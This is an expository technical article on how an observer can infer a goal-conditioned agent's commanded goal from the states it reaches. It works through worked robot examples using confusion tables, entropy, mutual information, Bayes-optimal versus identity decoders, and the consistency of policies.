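# How well an observer can recover an agent's commanded goal from the states it reaches

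## The observer's problem and the concepts it needs

Goal recovery is the problem of inferring an agent's assigned goal from its behavior. It draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take, and on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels.

In a simple case, a dispatcher sends a delivery robot to one of three rooms, A, B or C. An observer who did not hear the order later finds the robot in room B. The order was probably for B if the robot reliably follows orders, but a robot that ends up in B on half its trips, whatever the order, could also be there. What the observer can conclude depends on how the robot behaves under all three orders, including the two that the dispatcher did not give.

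### From a command to a reached state

The *commanded goal*, G, is the dispatcher's order. It stays fixed for one run, or episode, and the observer never sees it. The observer's evidence is the *reached state*, S', which here is the room the robot occupies at a fixed final step. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The toy robot's state is just its room, but a real robot's state would also include its battery level and speed. At each step the robot takes an action a in its current state s, and the environment moves it to a new state s' with probability p(s' | s, a). The outcome is uncertain because, for example, the floor may be slippery or a door may stick.

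The robot's behaviour comes from a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule for choosing actions based on the current state and the commanded goal. It is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s under goal g. At the same junction, the robot may turn left under order A and right under order B. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) also lets the rule change from one step to the next. A policy can ignore the goal and still meet the definition, for example by turning left at every junction under every order. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained over longer horizons respond less to small changes in the goal and more to the current state.

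Once the starting state s₀ is fixed, the policy and the environment together determine how likely each reached state is under each command. For a single step the calculation is

p(s' | g) = Σₐ π(a | s₀, g) p(s' | s₀, a),

and for longer episodes the sum runs over every path from s₀ to s'. The results form a *confusion table*, with one row per goal and one column per state. The robot's might look like this:

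| Commanded goal | Ends in A | Ends in B | Ends in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

This robot reaches the commanded room on 80% of its trips. The same table would result if the robot always chose the right turning but the floor carried it off course one time in five, or if the floor were perfect but the robot chose a wrong turning one time in five. The difference matters for repairing the robot but not for guessing which room was commanded.

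The observer also needs a *prior*, meaning the probabilities of the candidate goals before any evidence comes in. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, are careful about whose prior it is. It belongs to whoever is doing the inferring, and it may stand for plain ignorance or for how often each goal has come up in the past. Bayes' rule then combines it with the table:

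p(g | s') = p(g) p(s' | g) / p(s').

With a uniform prior of one third for each room, an observer who finds the robot in B should assign a probability of 80% to an order for B and 10% to each of the others. If the observer instead knows that two thirds of all orders are for A and one sixth each are for B and C, then finding the same robot in B makes the probability of an order for B only about 62%, while the probability of an order for A rises to about 31%.

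To name a single goal, the observer still needs a decoder, a rule for turning reached states into guesses. An observer using the identity decoder guesses the state reached, while one using the Bayes-optimal decoder guesses the most probable goal.

### The command as a message

The mathematics for this situation predates reinforcement learning. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. A source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, noise in the channel distorts the signal, and a receiver tries to reconstruct the message. Shannon set aside the message's meaning. For the engineering, it mattered that the message came from a set of possible messages and that the system had to work for any of them.

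Modirshanechi and colleagues apply this picture to agents. The command is the message, the policy and environment together form a noisy channel, and the receiver sees only the reached state. The confusion table is a channel in the information-theoretic sense because it lists the probability of each output given each input.

The robot and its observer form an unusual communication system, because nobody needs to have designed it to communicate. Shannon's engineer can choose an encoding that suits the channel, for instance by repeating each symbol, but the observer has to work with whatever encoding results from the robot's attempts to reach its room.

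### Uncertainty in bits

How uncertain is the observer before looking? The standard measure is *entropy*,

H(G) = Σ p(g) log₂ (1 / p(g)),

where the sum runs over the candidate goals and the unit is the bit. For four equally likely rooms the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions it takes to pin one down ("Is it A or B?", then "Is it the first of those?"). Unequal probabilities lower it. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, work through four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, and someone who asks about the likeliest outcome first, then the next, needs 1.75 questions on average. The match is not always exact, but the best questioning scheme always averages somewhere between H and H + 1 questions.

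*Conditional entropy*, H(G | S'), is the uncertainty left after the observer has seen the reached state, averaged over the states that might turn up. Take two equally likely rooms and a robot that reaches the commanded one 90% of the time and otherwise ends in the other. Before looking, the observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards, whichever room the robot is in, the odds are 90 to 10, and the entropy of those odds is

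0.9 log₂ (1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂ (1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

Polyanskiy and Wu treat the same case as a single binary digit sent down a line that flips it with a fixed probability. The formula gives the same answer for 10% as for 90%, so a robot that goes to the wrong room nine times in ten also leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the order. A robot that goes to the wrong room every time leaves none. In both cases, an observer who knows how often the robot errs can reverse the guess. The observer learns nothing from a robot that goes to either room half the time under both orders, since the full bit of uncertainty remains.

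*Mutual information* is the difference between the two entropies, or the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the goal:

I(G; S') = H(G) − H(G | S').

For the 90% robot, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. In an example with four equally likely goals, two corridors each lead to two rooms, and the robot always takes the correct corridor but then enters one of its two rooms at random. The observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the room reveals the correct corridor but leaves two equally likely goals, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information can never exceed H(G), which is log₂ N for N equally likely goals.

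Mutual information also equals H(S') − H(S' | G), which is often easier to calculate from a table. In the three-room table each column adds up to 1, so under a uniform prior the robot is equally likely to end in any room and H(S') = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Each row has an entropy of about 0.922 bits, so the mutual information is about 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.663 bits. When the robot succeeds on four trips out of five, seeing where it ends up therefore removes less than half of the observer's uncertainty about its goal.

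The success rate does not determine the mutual information either. Suppose the robot in the two-room example still reaches the commanded room 90% of the time, but breaks down in the corridor on its failed trips. The observer is then certain of the command after 90% of trips and still has 1 bit of uncertainty after the rest. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 bits, so the mutual information is 0.9 bits, compared with 0.531 bits for a robot with the same success rate whose failures end in the wrong room. It is higher because the observer cannot mistake a stranded robot for a successful one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar example, also with 0.9 bits.

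All of these measures are averages. Shannon showed that knowing one quantity never raises the average uncertainty about another, but a particular observation can raise the observer's uncertainty. Suppose the observer begins 90% sure that the order was for A, which is 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and the robot is the one that ends in the wrong room 10% of the time. If the robot turns up in B, it is equally likely that the order was for B and that the robot made a mistake. This happens on 18% of trips and raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. On the other 82%, the robot turns up in A and the uncertainty drops to about 0.095 bits. The average is 0.258 bits, so the mutual information is 0.211 bits. With the same robot, it would be 0.531 bits for an observer who started from even odds, so a figure for mutual information is hard to interpret without knowing the prior.

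### Why further processing cannot help

Could a cleverer analysis of the reached state extract more about the goal than the state contains? It could not, and the result behind this is the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose that X influences Z only by way of Y, a relationship written X → Y → Z and called a Markov chain. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

No processing of Y, whether or not it involves chance, can increase the information Y carries about X. A guess Ĝ that the observer computes from the reached state S' therefore satisfies I(G; Ĝ) ≤ I(G; S'). If I(G; S') is low, better software will not let the observer recover the goal reliably, though better evidence might.

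The inequality also puts kinds of evidence in order. The final state is part of the sequence of states, and the sequence of states is part of the full trajectory, which includes the actions as well. Modirshanechi and colleagues accordingly write, for an episode of K steps,

I(G; final state) ≤ I(G; all K states) ≤ I(G; full trajectory).

The gaps can be large. If the robot visits the commanded room and then always returns to its charging dock, the final state gives 0 bits of information about the command, while the sequence of states gives all 1.585 bits.

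Although a goal can affect the world only through the agent's actions, the states the agent reaches can carry more information about the goal than the actions do. The chain goal → actions → states would rule this out, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the chain is not valid when the agent reacts to the states it encounters. Suppose a robot starts in room A or B with equal probability, then stays or crosses over to finish in the commanded room. Under either command it crosses half the time, so a record of its actions alone carries 0 bits about the goal, while the final room carries 1 bit. The chain fails here because it omits the action's dependence on the starting room.

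### Where the question came from

Modirshanechi and colleagues set out to explain a puzzle about unsupervised skill learning rather than to study observers. In this kind of learning, an agent practises without external reward and builds up a repertoire of distinct behaviours, or skills. One influential family of methods trains the agent to maximise the mutual information between the skill it is using and the consequences of its behaviour, so that an observer could tell which skill it was using. Experiments had shown that skills learned this way help an agent reach goals later, but it was much less clear why making skills easy to identify should have this effect.

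Their argument uses the error rate of an observer who guesses the agent's goal. When success means being at the goal at a fixed final step, an observer who always guesses the state reached is right exactly as often as the agent succeeds. The agent's success rate therefore determines the observer's error rate, and Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty given an error rate, relates that error rate to mutual information. The observer is a proof device, and a lemma in an appendix states when this simple guess is the best possible.

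Ruiz-Serra and colleagues arrived at the same quantity through AI safety, while studying how to measure the power that people keep when AI systems assist them. They use the name *goal revelation* for the mutual information between a person's goal and the whole trajectory of states that follows. In their setting, the person has a goal that nobody commanded and that the assisting robot cannot see. The mathematics also applies to commanded goals because it requires only a hidden goal from a known list and a description of how behaviour depends on it.

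Working from a known list of candidate goals is less ambitious than discovering an agent's values or the reward function it is pursuing, where the observer has no short list of candidates and no table of how the agent would behave under each. Because the candidates here are fixed in advance, a goal missing from the list gets no probability, however well it would explain the behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that they did not consider goals outside the list and that a different list gives different numbers.

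Even perfect recovery of an agent's commands would not show what the agent values. Two robots could share the three-room table above even if one learned from rewards for arriving and the other learned by copying recordings of human couriers. Entropy, mutual information and the observer's error rate depend only on the table, the prior and the decoder, so they would be the same for both robots. An observer could name the commanded room as accurately as the table allows and still not know which robot was which, or what either would do without a command.

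## Choosing the candidate goals and the evidence

Before guessing, the observer has to decide which goals the agent might have and what evidence to use. These choices fix the rows and columns of the confusion table, so two observers of the same robot can get quite different tables.

### Which goals go on the list

Theoretical work usually lets every state be a possible goal, so the rows and columns carry the same labels and the identity decoder always returns a candidate goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues make this choice, and they also assume a finite number of states and a uniform prior.

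A list this inclusive contains goals that the agent cannot reach, and these reduce how much the observer can learn. In a small example from the same paper, an agent in state s has two actions, one that always leads to g₁ and one that always leads to g₂. If only g₁ and g₂ can be goals, a single step can reveal the goal completely, which is 1 bit of information. If s can be a goal too, an agent commanded to reach s must still move away from it, and either action looks like the pursuit of g₁ or g₂. The observer's initial uncertainty then rises to 1.585 bits, while the next state can provide at most 0.918 bits about the goal.

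A full state also contains more detail than most commands specify. A dispatcher who sends a robot to room B does not care about its battery level, so applied work uses a mapping φ that keeps only the features relevant to the goal. In *GCHR* (2025), a method for learning to reach goals from fewer trials, a goal g covers every state s with φ(s) = g. Continuous features, such as a position in metres, almost never match a goal exactly, so *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) counts a goal as reached within a threshold distance. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with the condition ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε.

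An observer facing such goals compares φ(S') with the candidates, but should also use the rest of the state, which can carry further information about the goal. By the data-processing inequality, I(G; φ(S')) ≤ I(G; S'). For example, if the robot takes a long route to A and a short one to B, a low battery is evidence for A even when the robot has broken down in the corridor.

Tolerances create a different problem because they can make goals overlap. With ε = 0.6 metres and two target points 1 metre apart, a robot halfway between them satisfies both goals, so an observer can't identify a single candidate as the one satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove one of their results only for goals that never overlap, because the proof relies on an observer who guesses whichever goal the agent satisfied.

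Some commands constrain the route as well as the destination. For example, an observer can't tell from an agent's final position whether it obeyed "never enter the room". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle such commands by defining a goal as the set of trajectories that satisfy it. They also define a certificate time, the first step at which the path so far guarantees success however the episode continues. For a command to reach a room, this is the step when the agent enters, but for "never enter the room" it is the end of the episode. Such goals can become ordinary sets of states if each state also records the history that led to it, but this makes the state space far larger.

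A single path can pass through several target rooms, so the overlap problem returns. One remedy in the same paper is to count only the first target the agent enters. Under this rule, a robot sent to C counts as having failed if it passes through A first, even if it then reaches C. The rule makes the goals disjoint but understates what the robot can do.

If goals can be arbitrary sets of paths, there are too many for an observer to list. Even three rooms and two steps allow nine paths from a fixed start, and so 511 non-empty sets of paths. The observer therefore has to choose a shortlist, and the calculation does not correct for a bad one. An observer who finds the robot from the first table in B assigns a probability of 80% to an order for B. Suppose there is also a fourth order, "recharge", which is as common as each of the other three, and the only dock is in B. With that row added to the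 table, the observer would assign 50% to "recharge" and only 40% to an order for B.

The observer with three rows gets no warning that a goal is missing, because Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 whatever the observer sees. An observation that is very unlikely under every listed goal would suggest that one is missing, but a robot sitting in B is ordinary. Adding a row for "something else" does not solve the problem, since the observer would have to fill it with the probabilities of each outcome under goals that nobody has specified. Success probabilities, error bounds and mutual information have the same limit, because they measure only how well the evidence separates the listed goals.

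### What the observer looks at

The simplest evidence is S_K, the state at a step K chosen in advance. It matches a definition of goal-reaching that Modirshanechi and colleagues call *exact timing*, where the agent succeeds only if it is at the goal at step K. An agent that reaches the goal early and is elsewhere at step K has failed. The success probability for goal g is p(S_K = g | g).

The observer could instead look at a random moment. Let the time of the look follow a geometric distribution,

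p(K = t) = (1 − γ)γ^(t−1),

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and the average wait is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps for γ = 0.9. Modirshanechi and colleagues write the state at that moment as S_γ,+. It matches the *persistent goal* definition, under which the agent earns 1 − γ for every step it spends at the goal and each further step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. The expected total is

(1 − γ) Σₜ γ^(t−1) p(S_t = g | g),

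which is exactly the probability of finding the agent at its goal at the random moment. With γ = 0.9, a robot that enters the commanded room at step 3 and stays there scores 0.9² = 0.81. If it leaves again after one step and never returns, it scores 0.081.

Under the third definition, the *opportunity window*, the agent has to reach the goal at some point within K steps, as with a paper due by a deadline. Arriving for the first time at step t earns γ^(t−1), and later visits earn nothing. The matching evidence is a vector with one entry per state. If T_g is the step of the first visit to g, the entry is

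F_g = γ^(T_g − 1) when T_g ≤ K, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and K = 4, and the robot passes through A, A, C and A. Its vector over the three rooms is (1, 0, 0.81). The vector records the time of each first visit but not the final return to A.

Because this evidence is a vector and not a state, the observer cannot guess that the goal is the state reached, and success no longer implies that the goal is recognisable. With γ = 1, a robot that tours every room within the window succeeds under every command, but its vector is always (1, 1, 1), so the observer learns nothing about the command from it. The general information bound for this vector is therefore only a lower bound.

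The *full trajectory* of states and actions, finally, belongs to no single one of the three definitions.

### Jumping or taking the bridge

The choice among these definitions can look like bookkeeping, but Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that it can change what the best agent does. In their example an agent has to cross a river. It can jump at once, or walk one step to a better spot and jump from there, or keep walking and cross by a bridge that gets it to the goal for certain at step 3. A failed jump ends the attempt. They put the chance of an immediate jump succeeding at 8%. Take 10% for the later jump, γ = 0.5 and K = 2, and let the agent stay at the goal once it is there. The plans then score as follows:

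| Plan | Exact timing | Persistent goal | Opportunity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** |
| Walk one step, then jump | **0.10** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Take the bridge | 0 | **0.25** | 0 |

Each definition gives a different best way to reach the goal. More generally, if the two jumps succeed with probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, the three definitions disagree in this way whenever max(√ε₁, ε₂) < γ < ε₁/ε₂. The prior over goals does not affect the result, because the goal is given.

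An observer who uses the wrong definition can misidentify the goal. If the observer looks at step 2, the bridge-taker is never at its goal, so guessing that the goal was the state reached is wrong every time. An observer who knew the agent's habits might still recognise the goal by seeing the agent head for the bridge.

The same split appears in trained agents. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a method that rewards it only for arriving quickly. With their deepest network (32 layers), it entered the goal region in 100% of episodes but spent a negligible share of each 1,000-step episode there, because it lunged at the target and fell over. When they changed the training target to 32 consecutive steps at the goal, the humanoid learned to slow down and stayed for nearly 600 steps. A four-legged "ant" trained only to arrive quickly also reached the goal in 100%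 of episodes, but it stayed for more than 800 steps because it could overshoot and walk back. So the gap between the definitions depends on the body and the environment as well as on the training. An observer checking at a random moment would rarely find the humanoid trained only for speed in its goal region, though the place where it fell might still reveal the goal.

An agent's training method is a reasonable clue to which definition it follows. In its simplest form, Hindsight Experience Replay relabels an episode as if its final state had been the goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues link this relabeling to exact timing. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to distinguish states that tend to follow an action from states that do not, fits the persistent goal.

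A description such as "the agent minimises its distance to the goal" is too loose. *ChronoSRL* (2026) points out that a distance learned only from successful arrivals is the same for two actions that take equally many steps, even if one of them fails far more often. Such a distance also ignores everything after arrival. To fix this, the paper adds a second term for time spent near the goal, which gets more weight when episodes often end early, for example in a fall.

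Under some conditions, the observer need not worry about which definition to choose. All three definitions coincide when the agent has a single step. If the outcome of every action is certain, the shortest path is best for both the persistent goal and the opportunity window. And if the agent can wait in any state and γ = 1, reaching the goal in time and staying there is optimal for both the opportunity window and exact timing. The last two results concern only optimal policies, so a less capable agent may still look successful by one definition and hopeless by another.

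### Which evidence is richer

The first-visit vector ranks below the full sequence of states, as the final state does, because the observer can calculate it from that sequence:

I(G; F) ≤ I(G; all K states).

Neither the final state nor the first-visit vector is always more informative than the other. If a robot tours all three rooms and finishes in the commanded one, an observer can identify the goal from its final state but, with γ = 1, learns nothing about the goal from its vector. The reverse is true of the earlier robot that always returned to its charging dock.

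The state at a random time can carry more information about the goal than the K-step sequence, because the random time can fall after step K. For example, if a robot idles for K steps under every command and only then heads for its commanded room, its K-step trajectory reveals nothing about the goal, but its state at a random later time does. By the data processing inequality, the random-time state carries no more information about the goal than the full infinite sequence of states, as long as the observation time does not depend on the goal or the path.

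An observer who already knows the probabilities should record the full trajectory, since extra evidence never lowers the mutual information. But three rooms and ten steps allow 59,049 sequences of rooms, and the observer needs a probability for each sequence under each goal. If the observer records a single reached state instead, it needs only three probabilities per goal. The choice of evidence also matters in skill learning, where evidence that does not match the later task can lower an agent's performance on it.

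### A confusion table for three rooms

The robot with 80% in every row is too tidy to test an observer's methods. Consider a less even one, with rooms A, B and C as the candidate goals, a uniform prior, and the room at an exact step K as the evidence:

| Commanded goal | Reaches A | Reaches B | Reaches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The numbers are made up for illustration. When ordered to go to A, the robot gets there on 40% of its trips and ends up in C on the rest. Perhaps the door to A often sticks and the robot drives on to the next room.

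Each row adds up to 1, because every trip ends in one of the three rooms. The columns add up to 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5, and dividing these by three gives the overall chance of ending in each room: about 23% for A, 27% for B and 50% for C. So half of all trips end in C, although only a third of the orders are for C.

The table holds for one start state, say the corridor. If the robot started inside room A, the sticking door would not matter, and the first row might be 1, 0, 0. An observer who does not know where the robot started has to average the tables for the possible starts, weighted by how often each occurs. If the orders do not depend on the start, the averaged table never gives more information about the goal than the separate tables do on average, and it usually gives less.

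## Choosing a decoder, and when the identity rule is already optimal

In the uneven three-room table, half of all trips end in C, although only a third of the orders are for C. An observer who finds the robot in C might therefore hesitate to guess that the order was for C. To judge whether the identity decoder is good enough, we compare how often it is right with how often the best possible decoder would be right.

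### Picking one entry from each column

The identity decoder is right exactly when the robot ends in the commanded room. With N equally likely goals, its success probability is the average of the table's diagonal entries:

P(identity) = (1/N) Σ_g p(S' = g | g).

For any other decoder, let d(s') be its guess when the observer sees state s'. That guess is right if the goal was d(s') and the agent then reached s', which happens with probability (1/N) p(s' | d(s')). So choosing a decoder means picking one entry from each column of the table, and the decoder's success probability is the sum of its picks divided by N. The identity decoder picks the diagonal entries. The Bayes-optimal decoder picks the largest entry in each column:

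P(Bayes) = (1/N) Σ_s' max_g p(s' | g).

No decoder can do better than one that picks the largest entry in each column. If two entries tie, either will do. A decoder that picks at random gets an average of the entries it picks from, which can't exceed the largest entry.

Computer-security researchers use the same quantity, with a secret in place of the goal and a system's output in place of the reached state. *Bayes Security* (2020) uses the term Bayes vulnerability for an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (2020) uses the sum of column maxima to measure how much a data release reveals when all secrets are equally likely.

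The three rows of the uneven table are (0.4, 0, 0.6) for an order to go to A, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for B and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for C. The diagonal entries are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, so the identity decoder succeeds 1.9/3 = 63.3% of the time. Each is also the largest entry in its column, so the Bayes-optimal decoder has the same success rate.

This may seem odd, since a robot sent to A usually ends in C. But that is a comparison along a row, and the observer has to compare entries down a column. When the robot is in C, the observer needs to know which order most often leads to C, and the answer is still the order for C (0.8 against 0.6). Dividing each column by its total gives the observer's probabilities:

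| Robot found in | Order was for A | Order was for B | Order was for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **57%** | 29% | 14% |
| B | 0% | **87.5%** | 12.5% |
| C | 40% | 7% | **53%** |

Even the best guess can be unreliable. An observer who finds the robot in C and guesses C is wrong almost half the time, and no other rule for a single episode would do better.

### Consistency and its converse

Modirshanechi and colleagues identify a property of the policy, which they call *consistency*, that makes the two decoders equally good. A policy is consistent if, from every starting state, it attains each goal g at least as well when pursuing g as when pursuing any other goal g′. Under exact timing, the chance of attaining g while pursuing g′ is p(S_K = g | g′), the entry in row g′ and column g. The same holds for a persistent goal if the observer looks at a random moment. In both cases, consistency means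 that no entry in a column is larger than the diagonal entry.

By their Lemma D.1, the identity decoder and the Bayes-optimal decoder have the same error probability when the policy is consistent and the goals are equally likely. Consistency gives max_g p(s' | g) = p(s' | G = s') for every state s', so each column maximum in the Bayes-optimal formula is a diagonal entry, and the sums in the two formulas are equal.

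The converse holds as well, for any one starting state. Subtracting the formulas gives

P(Bayes) − P(identity) = (1/N) Σ_s' [max_g p(s' | g) − p(s' | G = s')].

Every bracket is zero or positive, so the sum is zero only if every bracket is zero. The two decoders therefore tie exactly when each diagonal entry is the largest in its column.

The tie breaks if the door to A sticks more often. Suppose a robot sent to A now gets there on only 10% of its trips and ends in C on the other 90%, while the other two rows stay the same. The robot then reaches C more often when sent to A (0.9) than when sent to C (0.8), and it reaches A most often when sent to B (0.2). The Bayes-optimal decoder therefore guesses A when the robot is in C and B when it is in A or B, and never guesses C. It succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the identity decoder.

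An observer can sometimes confirm that the tie holds from the agent's success rates alone. Let d_g be the success rate for goal g. An agent pursuing g′ misses with probability 1 − d_g′, so its chance of ending at g is at most 1 − d_g′. If d_g + d_g′ ≥ 1 for every pair of goals, no entry can exceed the diagonal entry in its column. In the original table the success rates are 40%, 70% and 80%, and the smallest sum of two is 110%, so the identity decoder is optimal. With the worse door, the rates for A and B add up to only 80% and the test fails. The identity decoder may still be optimal when the test fails, since the agent's misses might be spread thinly over many states.

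The lemma requires every state to be a possible goal, so it does not cover the two-room robot that reaches the commanded room 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down in the corridor. The corridor is not a possible goal, so the identity decoder has no valid guess when the robot is stranded there, and it succeeds 90% of the time. The Bayes-optimal decoder also guesses on the failed trips, gets half of them right and succeeds 95% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the identity rule to cover such cases. Their decoder guesses whichever goal the trajectory satisfies, or a fixed default goal when it satisfies none, and also succeeds 95% of the time in this example.

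Not knowing the starting state can also hide an inconsistency. Suppose a robot is commanded to go to one of two rooms. It always goes to the commanded room when it starts at the north entrance and to the other room when it starts at the south entrance, and it starts at the north entrance three times in four. An observer who does not know the entrance has an averaged table with 0.75 on the diagonal, so the identity decoder is optimal and succeeds 75% of the time. An observer who knows the entrance can reverse the guess for southern starts and always be right.

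### Relabelling the goals

The two decoders differ most when an agent responds reliably to its commands but carries out the wrong ones. Suppose someone rewires the robot so that an order for A produces the behaviour that used to follow an order for C, an order for B produces the old behaviour for A, and an order for C produces the old behaviour for B:

| Commanded goal | Reaches A | Reaches B | Reaches C |
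|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.8** |
| B | **0.4** | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.1 |

The diagonal entries now add up to 0.2, so the identity decoder's success probability drops from 63.3% to 6.7%, below the 33.3% that random guessing would give. Each column still contains the same three numbers in a different order, so its maximum is unchanged. The Bayes-optimal decoder therefore still succeeds 63.3% of the time, by guessing B when the robot is in A, C when it is in B, and A when it is in C.

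Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general result for mutual information in their Proposition 3. Suppose the goals are equally likely and are permuted by any σ, so that pursuing g produces the outcomes that pursuing σ(g) used to produce. The mutual information between goal and trajectory stays the same. It equals the entropy of the outcome minus the average entropy within a row, and the permutation only reorders the rows. Reordering changes neither the overall distribution of outcomes, which is the average of the rows, nor the average row entropy.

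The agent's success rate is not protected in this way. If the agent never reached one goal while pursuing another before the change, its success rate afterwards is zero for every goal that σ moves. The rewired three-room robot still succeeds 6.7% of the time only because the original robot sometimes entered the wrong room.

In their two-goal example, one interface behaves like the robot that breaks down in the corridor on 10% of its trips. A second interface is identical except that it swaps the goals. For both interfaces, the mutual information between the trajectory and the goal is 0.9 bits, and the Bayes-optimal decoder's success probability is 95%. But the user's success rate is 90% with the first interface and zero with the second, so neither measure is enough to guarantee a minimum success rate for the user.

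Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) ran into the same problem in *First Contact* when they looked for a way to score human–machine interfaces without knowing what the user wants to do. Randomly permuting the keys of a keyboard makes it much harder to use, but the mutual information between keypresses and typed characters stays the same because each key still produces one character. They therefore added a second term, the mutual information between the current situation and the user's command, on the assumption that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. They tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people using keyboard and eye-gaze interfaces. Its rank correlation with task performance averaged 0.43 across domains, and the highest-scoring interface in each domain also performed best. This remedy depends on the user getting confused, so it would not detect the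 rewired robot if the dispatcher went on issuing orders as before.

Relabelling is harmless when the labels are arbitrary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent practising skills it has numbered itself loses nothing if it swaps the numbers of skills 1 and 2. A commanded goal is different because its label specifies what someone wants to happen.

Standard training for goal-reaching uses a fixed identity decoder, which ties each goal label to the state the agent should reach. In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent's reward increases with the probability a decoder assigns to its goal given the current state. If the decoder is a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the current state, this reward is, up to constants, minus the squared distance to the goal, so an agent that went to the wrong places would earn less.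 If the decoder is learned alongside the agent, the two could settle on a labelling that matches goals to the wrong states without losing any reward.

### Where consistency comes from

An optimal policy is always consistent. Modirshanechi and colleagues define a goal-conditioned policy as optimal if it attains every goal, from every state, as well as any policy could. The behaviour it uses to pursue g′ could also be used to pursue g, so that behaviour cannot attain g better than the one the policy uses for g.

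The policy has to be optimal for the definition of success that matches the observer's evidence, though. The agent that crosses the river by the bridge is optimal for a persistent goal, but it is never at its goal at step 2. If a command for some other destination ever puts the agent at that goal at step 2, the diagonal entry is not the largest in its column for an observer who looks at that step.

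An agent can be consistent without reliably reaching its commanded goals. The three-room robot is consistent even though it misses A more than half the time. A robot that ignores its orders is also consistent, because its rows are identical and so the entries in each column tie. Its diagonal entries add up to 1, so both decoders succeed with probability 1/N, and the identity decoder is optimal only because no decoder can beat blind guessing.

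What about an agent that is far from optimal and inconsistent? If it has a fixed set of skills, Proposition F.1 of the same paper shows that choosing among them in the right way always makes it consistent. For a starting state s₀ and a goal g, the agent should use the skill z that attains g best from s₀:

f(s₀, g) = argmax_z J(s₀, g, z),

where J(s₀, g, z) measures how well skill z attains g from s₀. The skill chosen for another goal g′ was also a candidate when the agent chose a skill for g, so it cannot attain g better than f(s₀, g) does.

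This repair works on the rewired robot. If its three rows are labeled skills 1, 2 and 3, then skill 2 has the largest entry in column A, skill 3 in column B and skill 1 in column C. Assigning these skills to the three goals restores the original table and brings the identity decoder back to 63.3%.

For the robot with the worse door, the rule assigns the old behaviour for B to both A and B, and the old behaviour for A to C. The diagonal entries become 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the identity decoder's success probability rises from 53.3% to 60%. This matches the Bayes-optimal decoder's score before the change, because the agent now picks the best skill in each column, a choice the observer would otherwise have had to make. But orders for A and B now produce identical behaviour.

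The mapping may need to depend on the starting state. Suppose turning left leads to A from the north entrance but to B from the south entrance, and turning right does the reverse. If the robot always turns left for A and right for B, it is consistent from the north and always wrong from the south. The only fixed assignments that are consistent from both entrances give A and B the same skill, so the robot ignores its orders. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that choosing skills by starting state is standard practice in this kind of training. But the agent needs to know how well each skill attains each goal, and with poor estimates it could pick the wrong skill and remain inconsistent.

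### Unequal priors

When some goals are more common than others, a decoder still picks one entry from each column, but the observer first has to multiply each row by the prior probability of its goal. The success probabilities become

P(identity) = Σ_g p(g) p(S' = g | g),

P(Bayes) = Σ_s' max_g p(g) p(s' | g).

By the same argument as before, the two are equal exactly when prior times diagonal entry is the largest product in every column:

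p(g) p(S' = g | g) ≥ p(g′) p(S' = g | g′) for every g and g′.

Consistency no longer guarantees this. Suppose there are two rooms and 90% of orders are for A. The robot reaches A on 70% of the trips when it should and otherwise ends in B, and it always reaches B when the order is for B. This robot is consistent, since 0.7 is more than 0 and 1 is more than 0.3. The weighted table is:

| Order | Ends in A | Ends in B |
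|---|---|---|
| A (prior 0.9) | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| B (prior 0.1) | 0 | 0.10 |

The identity decoder succeeds 0.63 + 0.10 = 73% of the time. But a robot in B is more likely to be there because it failed to reach A (0.27) than because it was sent to B (0.10), so the best guess is A in both rooms, which succeeds 90% of the time.

An observer could do that without looking at the robot. *Bayes Security* describes a measure called additive leakage, which is how much seeing the evidence raises the chance of a correct guess. Here it is zero, because A remains the most probable goal whichever state the robot reaches. The reached state still carries about 0.16 bits about the goal. An observer who sees the robot in A becomes certain that the commanded goal was A, and one who sees it in B lowers the probability of A from 90% to about 73%.

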